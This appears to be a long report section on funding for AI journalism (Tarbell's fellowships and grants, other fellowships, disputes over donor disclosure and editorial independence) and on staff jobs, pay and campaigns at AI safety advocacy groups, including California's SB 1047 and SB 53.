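In October 2026 Tarbell announced a much larger grant programme for organisations and shows. Tarbell plans to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027 to fund new reporting teams, investigative units and media ventures, as Roush (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*. Newsrooms can apply until 11 December 2026. The programme shares many priorities with the smaller grants and adds others, such as lobbying, campaign finance and AI's "transformative potential".

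*AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) first reported the plan and describes Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists almost $26 million given to Tarbell since 2022, 89 percent of it by Coefficient Giving.

Most of the new grants should fall between $50,000 and $500,000, though a few may be in the millions. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, compares the pledge with the roughly $400,000 that Tarbell committed over the previous four years. An AI system drafted that article and Abu-Fadel edited it. The $400,000 can hardly include the fellowship, as the article seems to imply it does, because a dozen fellows at $50,000 each would already have cost more. The figure makes sense if it covers only the grants for individual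 stories.

The first two awards were $250,000 to NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a new show about AI. The NPR grant is roughly what two senior fellows will earn in 2027–28. Individuals can't apply for this money, but they may be able to apply for the jobs it pays for, which newsrooms will probably advertise in 2027.

### Who owns *Machine Gods*

Roose, formerly of *The New York Times*, and Newton present *Machine Gods* twice a week. They own and produce the show, while NPR licenses it and sells the sponsorships, as NPR's public editor, Kelly McBride, explains in NHPR's *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal*. NPR (2026) called the show a "major programming acquisition" when it announced it in September, but NPR didn't buy it. Tarbell's $480,000 therefore presumably supports the hosts' own business, and only the $250,000 for the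 reporting team is a grant to NPR's newsroom.

Ownership also determines who checks the work. McBride found that NPR's editors don't review episodes before release, except for excerpts that air on NPR's radio news programmes. A radio version due in early 2027 will get NPR's standard editorial review. NPR's communications department compared the arrangement to *Fresh Air*, a long-running interview programme whose episodes NPR doesn't review either. McBride points out that *Fresh Air* is made by a public radio station that knows NPR's ethical standards well.

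The hosts read the adverts themselves, which only one of NPR's own presenters does. Most of the sponsors McBride heard were AI companies or close to the industry, including Lovable, which makes an AI app builder. Another sponsor of this show about AI was 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that lists AI journalism as a career. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, and Newton disclosed this at the start of the segment that NPR broadcast after the elections.

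Few people starting out could copy this arrangement. Roose and Newton had already built an audience with *Hard Fork*, a technology podcast at *The New York Times*, and they could take much of their reputation with them. Still, the show combines most of the ways of paying for AI journalism. It has a licensing deal, sponsors and a philanthropic grant, and Newton has a newsletter with its own subscribers.

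### Fellowships with other priorities

The Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that funds journalism, runs a ten-month AI Accountability Fellowship worth up to $25,000. The nine fellows for 2026–27 come from five continents. They are investigating data centres and other physical infrastructure, surveillance, and the models governments use to make decisions, according to the Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*. Fellows learn to audit algorithms, obtain documents and investigate using public online sources, and at the end they write up their methods for other reporters.

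This programme is for people who want to report on harm that AI is doing now. The Pulitzer Center complains that large technology companies are "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives", and presents reporting on "real and current impact" as the alternative. Someone who wants to investigate whether a future model could escape its developers' control would probably do better elsewhere. The two kinds of reporting need many of the same skills, though, and sometimes happen at the same outlet. One of the nine works at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which has also hosted Tarbell fellows.

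The Pulitzer fellowship doesn't provide a newsroom placement. Five of the nine fellows already have posts at news organisations, and the other four are freelancers with an outlet lined up for their stories. The $2,500 a month would be a modest income in an expensive city, but it can pay for travel or for time away from routine assignments. Each fellow must also plan how to get their findings to the communities and policymakers who could use them, a requirement that is new this year and has no equivalent in Tarbell's advert.

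Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication about technology and democracy, pays its fellows $10,000 for a part-time year. They work remotely as contractors, contribute at least one piece a month and attend two meetings a month (Jahangir, 2025, *Call for Applications*). The pay comes to about $830 a month, so nearly everyone who takes the fellowship needs another income.

Even so, more than 2,200 people applied for 2026, and Tech Policy Press chose 10 of them, about one in 220. The odds at Tarbell may be quite different, because Tech Policy Press makes it easy to apply. It accepts lawyers, researchers and policy professionals as well as journalists, from any country, and doesn't require anyone to move or give up a job.

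Tech Policy Press's fellows also include people whom the Society of Professional Journalists would regard as advocates. Jake Laperruque works on surveillance policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaigning nonprofit in Washington, and Apar Gupta founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, which runs campaigns and brings court cases in India. Tech Policy Press publishes analysis and opinion alongside reporting and asks fellows to disclose conflicts of interest, so campaigners can write there openly as advocates.

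Some jobs with similar titles have little to do with covering AI. The Lenfest Institute's *Lenfest AI Collaborative and Fellowship Program*, which OpenAI and Microsoft support, gave five newsrooms grants to hire "AI fellows" for two years. The fellows mainly use AI to help the newsroom's business.

### Where fellows go next

Kai Williams was a Tarbell fellow at Understanding AI, a newsletter founded by the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Tarbell paid for his work during the placement, and Lee then hired him permanently. In the newsletter's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*, Lee told paying subscribers that their money now covered Williams's salary.

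Hiring a reporter is a large commitment for a small newsletter. If a subscription costs $100 a year, a $60,000 salary takes 600 subscribers before taxes and fees, and they have to keep renewing. A newsletter with one writer could rarely afford to hire a second just to find out whether subscribers would pay for one. Tarbell's money removed most of that risk by letting Lee work with Williams before taking on that commitment.

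Who pays a fellow's salary also matters when counting a programme's successes. Tarbell offered to fund extensions of up to 24 months for the 2025 cohort, so a fellow who is still at the same newsroom a year later may have been hired there, as Williams was, or may still be funded by Tarbell. Only a hire is good evidence that the beat can support another reporter.

Fellows from the other programmes tend to combine several kinds of work. Bansal was in the Pulitzer Center's first group of AI fellows in 2022. She then held a business journalism fellowship at Columbia University, and was freelancing when Tech Policy Press chose her for 2026. Tatiana Dias, a Brazilian investigative reporter, already had a long career in the country's newsrooms when she investigated labour abuses in the AI industry as a Pulitzer fellow in 2023–24. She joined the same Tech Policy Press group as Bansal. For both, the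 fellowships paid for specific periods of work in established careers. The Pulitzer Center says its former fellows have become leaders in the field, but they were already good reporters when it chose them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed Tarbell in November 2025, and Manifund reproduces the review. He thought Tarbell had sponsored at least one person who went on to do good work, but he wasn't sure "if people trying to do this even need fellowships", given how much technology reporting there already was. He still thought a fairly small sum could help somebody get started, and would have been happy to see Tarbell get more money. His doubt applies most to a reporter who could have found a staff job anyway, and less to a machine learning researcher with no published articles, whom few editors would hire without a trial.

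## Editorial independence when donors have a view

Tarbell's fellows often write about companies, laws and campaigns that Tarbell's donors care about, and occasionally about a donor. Newsrooms rely on the editorial firewall to keep donors out of story decisions, and on disclosure to tell readers where the money came from. Even one of Tarbell's harshest critics concedes that Tarbell doesn't dictate stories. Disclosure has been less consistent. Neither safeguard affects who gets hired as a reporter.

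### Who assigns and edits a funded story

During a placement, a fellow's story should go through the same editorial process as any other. The fellow pitches it or an editor assigns it, the editor decides whether it is ready, and the newsroom publishes it under its own name. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Semafor that fellows work under the newsroom's editors, not Tarbell. The Verge largely treats its fellows as junior employees. The Washington Examiner, which is critical of the programme, accepts that fellows' stories get the same fact-checking as everything else their outlets publish.

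The agreement behind a grant or placement should put editorial independence in writing. Like the Institute for Nonprofit News standard, the American Press Institute's principles for funded news give funders no right to review a story. They also forbid newsrooms to accept conclusions from a funder or promise outcomes in advance, so a newsroom that takes foundation money for a series on AI and jobs can't promise to find that AI destroys jobs. The principles also call for a review process for money tied to one beat, especially if the funder has an interest in related policy, as AI safety donors plainly do.

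Report for America's *Fundraising Guidelines* leave all publishing decisions to the host newsroom. Recipients of Tarbell's new institutional grants also keep full control of their reporting, according to Roush. Poynter has published a free toolkit to help funders manage conflicts of interest, according to Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*.

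Tarbell's own publication, *Transformer*, has detailed written rules. Its funders can't review stories or influence their framing. When reporters write about a funder or interview someone who works for one, they disclose the relationship. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company, but may cover its competitors if the article mentions the marriage. Staff can't own shares in individual companies they cover.

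Friendships are exempt from disclosure. This is a significant exemption because the field is small and donors, researchers and reporters are likely to meet socially, though a rule covering every friendship would be hard to apply.

### What readers find out, and for how long

A newsroom can disclose funding on the reporter's author page, in a line on the article, or in a note beside the donor's name. Few readers open an author page. A line at the end of an article reaches more people, but it may not mean much to them. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile newsletter article, complains that readers who see a notice of a Tarbell grant have never heard of Tarbell, which is probably true of most of them. The notice names only the intermediary, so a reader who wants to know about Coefficient Giving has to look it up.

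Tarbell's funders are fairly easy to look up because it lists them publicly. Report for America gives the names of donors of $5,000 or more on request, and a donor can ask to stay anonymous.

Some newsrooms set a stricter standard. Mother Jones' *Editorial Standards and Practices* requires journalists to disclose any reasonably perceived conflict of interest in the story itself. For a story about a donor, a disclosure on the author's page wouldn't be enough.

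It is less obvious when disclosure should stop. Understanding AI handled this well by telling subscribers the date it took over from Tarbell in paying Kai Williams. Most readers of a large newspaper will never get such a notice, and Transformer's rules don't cover what former fellows should disclose. A reporter is hardly independent of Tarbell a few days after its funding ends, particularly if they may want a grant later.

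### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In autumn 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had been making legal demands of nonprofits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, helps fund Tarbell, which was paying the reporter. The article didn't mention this.

OpenAI complained privately to NBC. According to Semafor, it objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. The Washington Examiner mentions the disclosure but not the complaint that led to it, so its readers could easily assume the disclosure had been there from the start.

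Manifund's database lists a single grant of $150,000 from the Future of Life Institute to Tarbell, about 0.6 percent of the Tarbell funding it records. It is hard to believe that so small a grant bought a favourable story. But the institute appeared in the article as a target of OpenAI's lawyers, and readers should have known about the connection. One sentence at publication would have been enough. Leaving it out gave OpenAI a legitimate complaint about a story whose facts it apparently didn't dispute.

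Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Semafor it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing its findings. An executive at an outlet that has worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI should have been examining its own conduct instead of looking for a conspiracy. Both may be right about OpenAI's motives, but neither remark explains why the disclosure came late.

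### The Fox News report and the dispute over disclosure

On 4 August 2026, Fox News published a broader criticism, reporting that TIME, The Verge and other major outlets weren't telling readers that a nonprofit backed by an Anthropic investor funded their AI reporters (Briceno, 2026, *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*).

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money reaches Tarbell, both invested in Anthropic, which creates a different conflict from the one at NBC. *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, an attack on Tarbell by the pseudonymous newsletter writer amuse on X, describes the investments. Tallinn led an early funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested alongside him. In 2025 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved an Anthropic stake worth an estimated $500 million into a nonprofit. A fellow's critical story about OpenAI could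 therefore help a competitor that Tarbell's donors have invested in, even if the story doesn't mention any donor. To disclose this, a newsroom would have to name the fellowship, the donor behind it and the donor's investment.

Crosson told Fox News that host outlets must disclose the fellowship on author pages, according to amuse on X. If so, Tarbell requires the least visible kind of disclosure and leaves the rest to each newsroom, which would explain why practice varies. According to the same newsletter, a fellow at USA Today disclosed her fellowship inside an article in November 2026, while The Verge's page identified its writer as a senior Tarbell fellow. The Verge may have changed its practice after August, or Briceno's complaint may have been about the missing investor rather than the missing fellowship.

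TIME faced the accusation again in September. Townhall's *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026) objected that two of the three reporters behind a cover story on self-improving AI had ties to Tarbell, and that TIME reportedly hadn't disclosed them. Townhall, a conservative opinion site, relied on a social media post for this. It conceded that the funding didn't necessarily make concerns about AI unfounded.

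An article can disclose its reporter's funding without telling readers that an expert it quotes works for an organization with the same donors. The newsletter amuse on X found that the fellow at USA Today and another at The Dispatch quoted the same expert. His employer shares two large donors with Tarbell. A reader who saw both articles might have assumed that the two newsrooms and the expert were independent of one another. The newsletter wants editors to mention shared donors wherever they matter to a story, which is reasonable when an article relies on one expert's judgment. If editors did this for everyone quoted, a large share of articles about AI policy would carry a funding note, and readers would soon stop noticing them.

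The same few donors have connections in unexpected places. When Semafor's Max Tani asked a leading thinker on nonprofit media ethics about the fellowship, that person declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### Whether donors dictate stories

The critics charge that donors dictate stories, that they decide which subjects get reporters, and that they pick reporters who already agree with them. Each of these three charges needs different evidence.

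There is very little evidence that donors dictate stories. The Washington Examiner's review identifies no story that a donor ordered or changed. amuse on X, which argues that Congress should ask AI experts about their funders, grants that in a narrow sense Tarbell doesn't dictate what its journalists write.

Tarbell's Crosson says the organization never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Naina Bajekal, director of communications at Coefficient Giving, Tarbell's largest donor, says the foundation has no involvement in coverage decisions. Both would presumably say this even if it weren't true. People at the newsrooms are better witnesses because their reputations depend on controlling what they publish, but they wouldn't speak on the record.

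The fellows' published work is more informative. Tani notes that some of their stories have been positive about AI and some have been critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor in Anthropic who could order stories would be unlikely to order ones critical of Anthropic. Newsrooms can also turn down all of a fellow's work. Semafor itself had a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing anything by them.

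amuse on X presents the coverage of Jensen Huang, who by its account resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026 and returned twelve days later, as a coordinated campaign. Transformer's editor published an article calling for Huang to go, and stories by four fellows appeared at four other outlets the next day. Seven fellows had bylines or credits on the story within four days. But reporters on the AI beat could hardly have ignored a crisis at Nvidia, whoever paid them. The newsletter doesn't count how many reporters without Tarbell's money covered it in the same days, and it says that *The New York Times* broke the original story with six reporters, none of them from Tarbell.

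A fellow who hopes for a second year, or a grant afterwards, may avoid a story that would embarrass a donor, even if nobody asks them to. The firewall between donors and journalists can't prevent this self-censorship, because it can happen without any contact between them.

### Whether donors decide which subjects get reporters

Tarbell publishes lists of priority subjects for its grants, both for single stories and for newsrooms. In the mid-2026 round for individual journalists, it also preferred projects meant for established and influential publications, according to Otoibhi's *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting*. The newsletter amuse on X reports that the grant criteria favour audiences with decision-making power and count "catalyzing policy change" as a success. It calls this lobbying with bylines. Legally, it is lobbying only if the stories push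 specific legislation, and newspapers have long boasted about investigations that led to a new law. Still, the criteria make it harder for Tarbell to argue that it only wants to inform people.

Donor money can change how much coverage a subject gets even when every story is fair. If a newsroom lays off ten reporters and then accepts a fellow to cover AI, it will cover more of AI and less of everything else, even though no editor there decided that AI mattered more than the courts or the schools. Grants for single stories can have the same effect on freelancers. Dossier puts the average at more than $7,600 per article, based on Tarbell's published figures, and a freelancer choosing between two investigations is likely to take that money into account.

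The Washington Examiner tried to measure the effect by reviewing the work of the 2025 fellows. AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, but the review doesn't include how often other AI reporters wrote about them, so it can't show that the fellowship made a difference. Many of the stories were about chatbots and eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating or the energy use of data centres, all of which a reporter could cover without worrying about human extinction. A fellow at the *South China Morning Post* wrote about a Chinese company whose research had become more efficient with AI, and a few days later about a study of the harm that flattering chatbots may do to mental health. The Examiner sees this as a sign that positive stories come with negative ones, but a technology reporter could just as easily write both in an ordinary week.

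Other beats have the same arrangement. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Anti-Nuke Charity Pays for CNN Reporter on Nuke Beat*, a CNN reporter who covers nuclear threats has support from the Outrider Foundation, a charity that believes the world can dismantle its nuclear weapons and urges people to contact Congress. Outrider's 2025 tax return shows $170,000 for a journalism fellowship, paid through an intermediary. Outrider also promotes the reporter's articles on its website, which makes them look more like the charity's own work than he or CNN may want. CNN named the donor in the press release that announced his hiring, whereas NBC's readers learned about the Future of Life Institute only after a complaint.

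### Whether donors pick reporters who already agree

The most serious charge is that donors can influence coverage without anyone breaking a rule. The X account amuse compares Tarbell to a donor who endows a university chair in AI safety. The donor never reads the professor's manuscripts, but the university now has a permanent reason to employ somebody who thinks AI is dangerous. In the same way, editors can have complete control over a reporter's copy even though somebody else decided what kind of reporter they would be offered.

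The best evidence that Tarbell selects fellows for ideology is its 2025 fellowship announcement, which called for applicants worried about AI. Tarbell has since dropped that wording and denies selecting for ideology. Newsrooms also interview candidates, but this is only a partial check because editors never meet the people Tarbell has already rejected.

The newsletter's writer also says he applied for a reporting grant and was turned down, as was every journalist he knows who is neutral or favourable towards AI. He gives no numbers and doesn't describe the proposals. Competitive grant programmes reject many good applicants, and people who apply in order to expose a funder may not send in their best ideas. His account is also about grants, where applicants have to explain what they plan to cover, so it is weaker evidence about the fellowship.

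Even a neutral selection process might produce a group of fellows who worry about AI, because people with that worry are more likely to want to spend a year covering it. To find out how much of any slant comes from its own choices, Tarbell could ask applicants about their views on AI risk, hide the answers from the people who mark the work test, and publish the offer rates for worried and unworried applicants with similar marks. If the unworried applicants were offered places less often, the critics would have a strong case.

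Tani, whose reporting is fairly favourable to the fellows, still thinks editors "may want to think twice" about journalists paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view, given how little the public trusts the media. That is a fair worry, but without such funding many newsrooms would have no AI reporter with nine months to learn the subject.

### OpenAI's own money in news

OpenAI also funds journalism organisations. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company committed another $10 million to the Lenfest Institute's programme that helps local newsrooms use AI, doubling its support. Microsoft had shared the cost before, but OpenAI is paying for the new round alone. The total matches the minimum that Tarbell has pledged to newsrooms by the end of 2027, but half of OpenAI's money is credits for its products.

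The American Journalism Project, which funds local nonprofit newsrooms, runs an AI studio with OpenAI's support. It reports that four newsrooms used AI in their fundraising and that their end-of-year donations rose by 30 percent. Wisconsin Watch, a nonprofit newsroom, used software to find claims worth checking in podcasts, radio shows and social media, which cut the time per published fact-check to an estimated sixth of what it had been. These success stories come from the organization that receives OpenAI's support, and donations might have risen for other reasons.

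OpenAI has also paid for new newsrooms. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Axios proposed that OpenAI fund an expansion of its local coverage and persuaded Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs and a longtime Democratic operative. The magazine says Lehane has lately tried to sway public opinion about AI through civic-minded projects.

Most of this money pays for newsrooms to use AI or to cover local news, so it has less direct influence on AI coverage than Tarbell's fellowships do. But the conflict of interest is more direct. Coefficient Giving has opinions about how governments should treat AI companies, while OpenAI is one of those companies and sells the tools it gives away. A newsroom that relies on free credits for its fundraising may have to start paying when they run out. It may also think harder before starting a long investigation of OpenAI. Tarbell doesn't accept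 donations from frontier AI companies, according to amuse on X, though it does accept them from people who have invested in one. The same disclosure rule should apply to both kinds of money. A newsroom with a Lenfest grant should disclose it in any article about OpenAI.

### What a funded reporter can do

A fellow has the most bargaining power before the placement starts, so that is a good time to ask to see the agreement between the intermediary and the newsroom. The fellow can check that it names the editor in charge, keeps drafts away from the intermediary and its donors, and doesn't let anyone withdraw the salary over a story. If the agreement requires only a note on the author page, the fellow can ask for one on every AI article as well.

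During the placement, the fellow should keep a list of the intermediary's donors and the main groups those donors fund. Tarbell publishes its donors' names, and Manifund's database covers many of the other grants. When a pitch involves anyone on the list, the fellow should tell the editor in writing straight away and suggest a disclosure sentence for the article. At NBC, that sentence could have been, "The Tarbell Center, which pays this reporter's salary, has received money from the Future of Life Institute." If the connection is too close, another reporter can take the story.

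Fellows should take the same care in choosing sources. A fellow writing about export controls on chips might find that all three experts in the draft work for groups that Coefficient Giving supports. Interviewing a fourth expert without that funding will improve the story more than a note disclosing it for the other three. The fellow should also ask the company in the story for a response early enough to use it, because a company that had a fair chance to answer has less reason to complain later.

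Over time, a fellow's best defence against accusations of writing for donors is their published work, such as articles that found a serious flaw in a well-known safety study or criticised Anthropic when the facts called for it. After the placement ends, fellows should leave the fellowship on their author page and keep mentioning it in stories about Tarbell or its donors for at least a couple of years.

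## Staff jobs at campaigning organisations

Campaigners work for organisations that care strongly whether a bill passes, whereas a Tarbell fellow's editor should be neutral about it. The best-paid campaigners lobby Congress, and employers choose them largely for their contacts there. Others draft legal text, deal with the press, organise volunteers or pressure companies.

### What the staff do in a week

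A government affairs lead is the organisation's chief lobbyist. The AI Policy Network, for example, lobbies in Washington for policies that would prepare the United States for AI far more capable than humans. According to its *Vice President of Government Affairs* (2026) advert, the person in that job is the main contact for half of the Senate's offices. They draft amendments, write questions for senators to ask at hearings, and keep colleagues up to date on votes and committee meetings. They also look for large bills that could carry a short provision on AI. The annual defence bill is a popular choice because Congress nearly always passes it. Encode says it got a provision into the 2025 bill requiring "positive human action by the President" for any nuclear launch.

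Much of the work is arranging meetings and following them up. At The Alliance for Secure AI, another Washington group, the lobbyist who covers the Senate decides whom to approach, prepares the material, leads the meeting and handles the follow-up. The Alliance also has a post for tracking AI bills in all 50 states. The person in that post has to decide which bills to leave alone, which is probably hard when somebody is asking for help with every bill.

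Policy advisers do similar work but are less senior and face more rejection. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and its *Policy Advisor* advert describes a typical day in the Washington office. The adviser emails dozens of legislative staffers in the morning, supports a senior colleague at a lunchtime briefing, meets congressional offices in the afternoon and improves the briefing materials in the evening. Advisers will hear "no" dozens of times, and ControlAI wants people who then try another approach.

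Lawyers at these groups draft bills and review bills drafted by others. They may also make sure the organisation itself complies with the law, though some groups give this work to someone else. The job in Encode's *Head of Operations* advert, for example, includes handling lobbying registrations and the relationship between Encode's charity and its 501(c)(4). At Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one lawyer's job includes outreach to practising lawyers and the courts, according to its *Legal Policy Counsel* advert.

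A communications adviser writes statements, offers exclusives to national news outlets and tries to comment on stories while reporters are still writing about them. The work may not be about the issue that drew the adviser to the field. The *Policy Communications Manager* advert from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) covers children's online safety, data centres, jobs and the effects of AI on vulnerable communities. These are real problems, and they give ARI something to discuss with lawmakers who have no interest in superintelligence. But someone who mainly wants to warn people about loss of control could find the job frustrating.

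Organising directors recruit volunteers, build email lists and local chapters, and run protests and call-in campaigns. Felix de Simone, who does this job at PauseAI US, started out in environmental policy. He told Transformer that the group welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. An organiser may therefore have to keep an artist who is angry about copyright and a programmer who fears extinction working on the same demand. PauseAI also forbids members to do anything illegal, and the organiser has to uphold that rule among volunteers, who can't be fired for breaking it.

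Corporate campaigners try to change a company's decisions through its customers, investors or staff. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index does this by scoring companies on things like tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. QuitGPT, a grassroots boycott, appeals to customers. Employees may have the most leverage because AI companies find them so hard to replace. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a 2018 letter, signed by more than 3,000 Google staff, that halted the company's work on AI for military targeting. That victory didn't last, as Google recently agreed to let the US government use its models for "all lawful purposes". Corporate campaigning on AI is newer than legislative work, so people who have run such campaigns for animal welfare or consumer protection have experience that few AI specialists can match.

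### The employers

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is large for this field. Its *Team* page lists 36 people, including one non-resident fellow. Nearly half of the staff have policy or research jobs, while only five have government affairs in their titles. ARI's president is Brad Carson, a former congressman who also helped found Public First.

Encode lists ten people, seven of them in Washington and the others in San Francisco, Sacramento and Boston. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was in high school. *The AI Policy Network*, a company profile by GoFractional, estimates that the AI Policy Network has about eight employees, five more than a year earlier. These three groups alone have more than 50 staff, so the estimate of roughly a hundred advocacy jobs in the whole field is probably out of date.

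Two other legislative groups have narrower programmes. The Secure AI Project develops and campaigns for state laws on the largest AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Secure AI Project* listing shows no vacancies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit, currently concentrates on the security of AI chips. Two of Encode's ten staff used to work for the Action Fund, so an applicant who makes a bad impression at one group may well meet the same people at the next.

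Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology files amicus briefs, runs a legal defence fund for whistleblowers, and joined the coalition against OpenAI's restructuring. The Midas Project is a watchdog that has exposed AI companies' political tactics and found cases where they weakened their safety policies. Its research resembles investigative reporting, and a journalist who is tired of staying neutral might enjoy it.

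PauseAI and ControlAI both campaign in public, but ControlAI also relies heavily on private meetings. It says it has briefed more than 160 British parliamentarians and that more than 110 lawmakers now support its campaign. Such counts are useful targets for a policy adviser, but they don't show what the lawmakers will do when a bill comes up. Besides publishing its index, the Future of Life Institute works on policy in the United States, the European Union and the United Nations, and funds other campaigners, including Encode.

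### What the jobs pay

The advertised salaries below are for full-time posts in Washington. The job covering the House of Representatives is from the AI Policy Network's *Director of Government Affairs* (2026) advert, and the federal affairs job is from Encode's *Director of Federal Affairs* advert.

| Job | Employer | Salary | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice president, government affairs (Senate) | AI Policy Network | $260,000–340,000 | at least eight years |
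| Director, federal affairs | Encode | $175,000–210,000 | three to ten years or more |
| Director, government affairs (House) | AI Policy Network | $140,000–180,000 | mid-career |
| Policy communications manager | Americans for Responsible Innovation | $115,000–135,000 | at least four to five years |
| Policy adviser | ControlAI | $90,000–160,000 | early career upwards |

ControlAI expects most new advisers to start in the lower half of its salary range, at $90,000 to $125,000. Its London office offered policy advisers £55,000 to £85,000 in 2025. ARI pays its communications manager the same salary that Tarbell will pay its senior fellows in 2027–28, but ARI asks for at least four or five years' experience, while Tarbell asks for seven.

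Pay for senior lobbyists seems to have risen quickly. The AI Policy Network's *Vice President of Government Affairs* (2025) advert offered $190,000 to $260,000 in September 2025. Eleven months later, the network advertised a similar job starting at $260,000. The newer job concentrates on the Senate, but the network is clearly willing to pay for people senators' offices already trust. Encode offers more than its advertised range to former congressional chiefs of staff and people of similar rank. It expects more than 40 hours a week as standard, and weekend work when something urgent comes up.

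### SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed

The fight over AI safety law in California shows how these jobs fit together. State Senator Scott Wiener was discussing AI safety by March 2023. That September he published an intent bill, an outline meant to attract backers, according to *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*. He introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024.

In California, outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill. Sponsors usually help write the text, find supporters and supply witnesses for hearings. SB 1047's sponsors included Encode, then called Encode Justice, and the Center for AI Safety. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a supporter's account of the campaign, the blogger guesses that the Center for AI Safety contributed technical expertise. Encode had a network of young activists who could tell legislators that their generation would live with the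 results.

As first written, the bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models before release and determine that each one "lacks hazardous capabilities", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. It would also have made them liable for certain harms. Proving that a model lacks a capability is much harder than proving it has one, because a tester may not have found the right prompt.

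The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and several trade groups opposed the bill. They said liability would crush small companies and that developers could go to jail if somebody misused their products. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes the second claim as misleading, but campaigners still had to answer it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the bill also alarmed some prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi.

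Encode and the Secure AI Project helped get SB 1047 through both chambers of the California legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill wasn't "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

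### SB 53, the bill that he signed

Newsom had also asked a group of experts to recommend another approach, which gave the campaigners a good idea of what he might accept. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) advised supporters of regulation to learn from the veto and adjust their next attempt. Wiener's office and the sponsoring groups were already working on one, and by January 2025 they had a placeholder bill, which held a place in the legislative calendar while they worked out the details.

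The expert group suggested transparency and protection for whistleblowers, and Senator Scott Wiener built SB 53 around those ideas. His office presented the bill as a way to turn safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made into law. This was a clever argument, because a company can easily call a new rule unworkable but has more trouble saying so about something it has publicly promised to do.

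The sponsors this time were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Their coalition from the first fight now included unions and other civil society groups. They also had to protect the bill from a proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation. A coalition of child safety advocates, state officials, artists and AI safety groups helped defeat the moratorium in 2025. Encode says it built and still runs that coalition.

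SB 53's opponents argued in private more than they had the year before. According to Transformer, they told Wiener's office that the bill would create pointless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Transformer. Campaigners can't use the press to answer arguments made only in private, so trusted contacts in the senator's office became more valuable.

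Technical knowledge was still useful. Thomas Woodside, a machine learning expert at the Secure AI Project, warned that the theft of model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, could enable catastrophes. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* quotes his warning in its account of the concessions made in the bill.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 only days before it passed, according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill*. Governor Newsom's office stayed out of the negotiations until August, then brokered the final terms. He signed the bill on 29 September 2025. Several states had considered AI bills, but SB 53 was the first one enacted that was aimed at potentially catastrophic risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

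### What the campaigners gave up

Wiener's team limited SB 53 to the largest companies and dropped a requirement for independent audits. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists further cuts. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, though they must send confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office. Cities and counties also lost the power to make their own rules for frontier models.

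Amendments on 5 September required companies to report some serious incidents only if they caused injury or death. For anyone worried about stolen model weights, this is a large concession, because the state would do better to hear about a theft while someone might still prevent the injury.

Whether these were good trades depends on what Newsom would have signed without them, which the campaigners couldn't know when they agreed. They had already seen with SB 1047 that a stronger bill could end up protecting nobody. Part of what Encode gave up in California later became law in Illinois, where SB 315 requires third-party audits of frontier AI companies' safety practices. Encode says it helped pass that law too.

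### Who gets the credit

Encode's website accurately says the group "formally sponsored and helped pass" SB 53, but the Secure AI Project could say the same. Wiener wrote the bill, Newsom's experts supplied its template, and Anthropic's support made the bill harder to describe as an attack on the industry. Newsom and Wiener both wanted credit for a landmark law, according to Project Liberty, a newsletter that summarises Politico's reporting on the negotiations.

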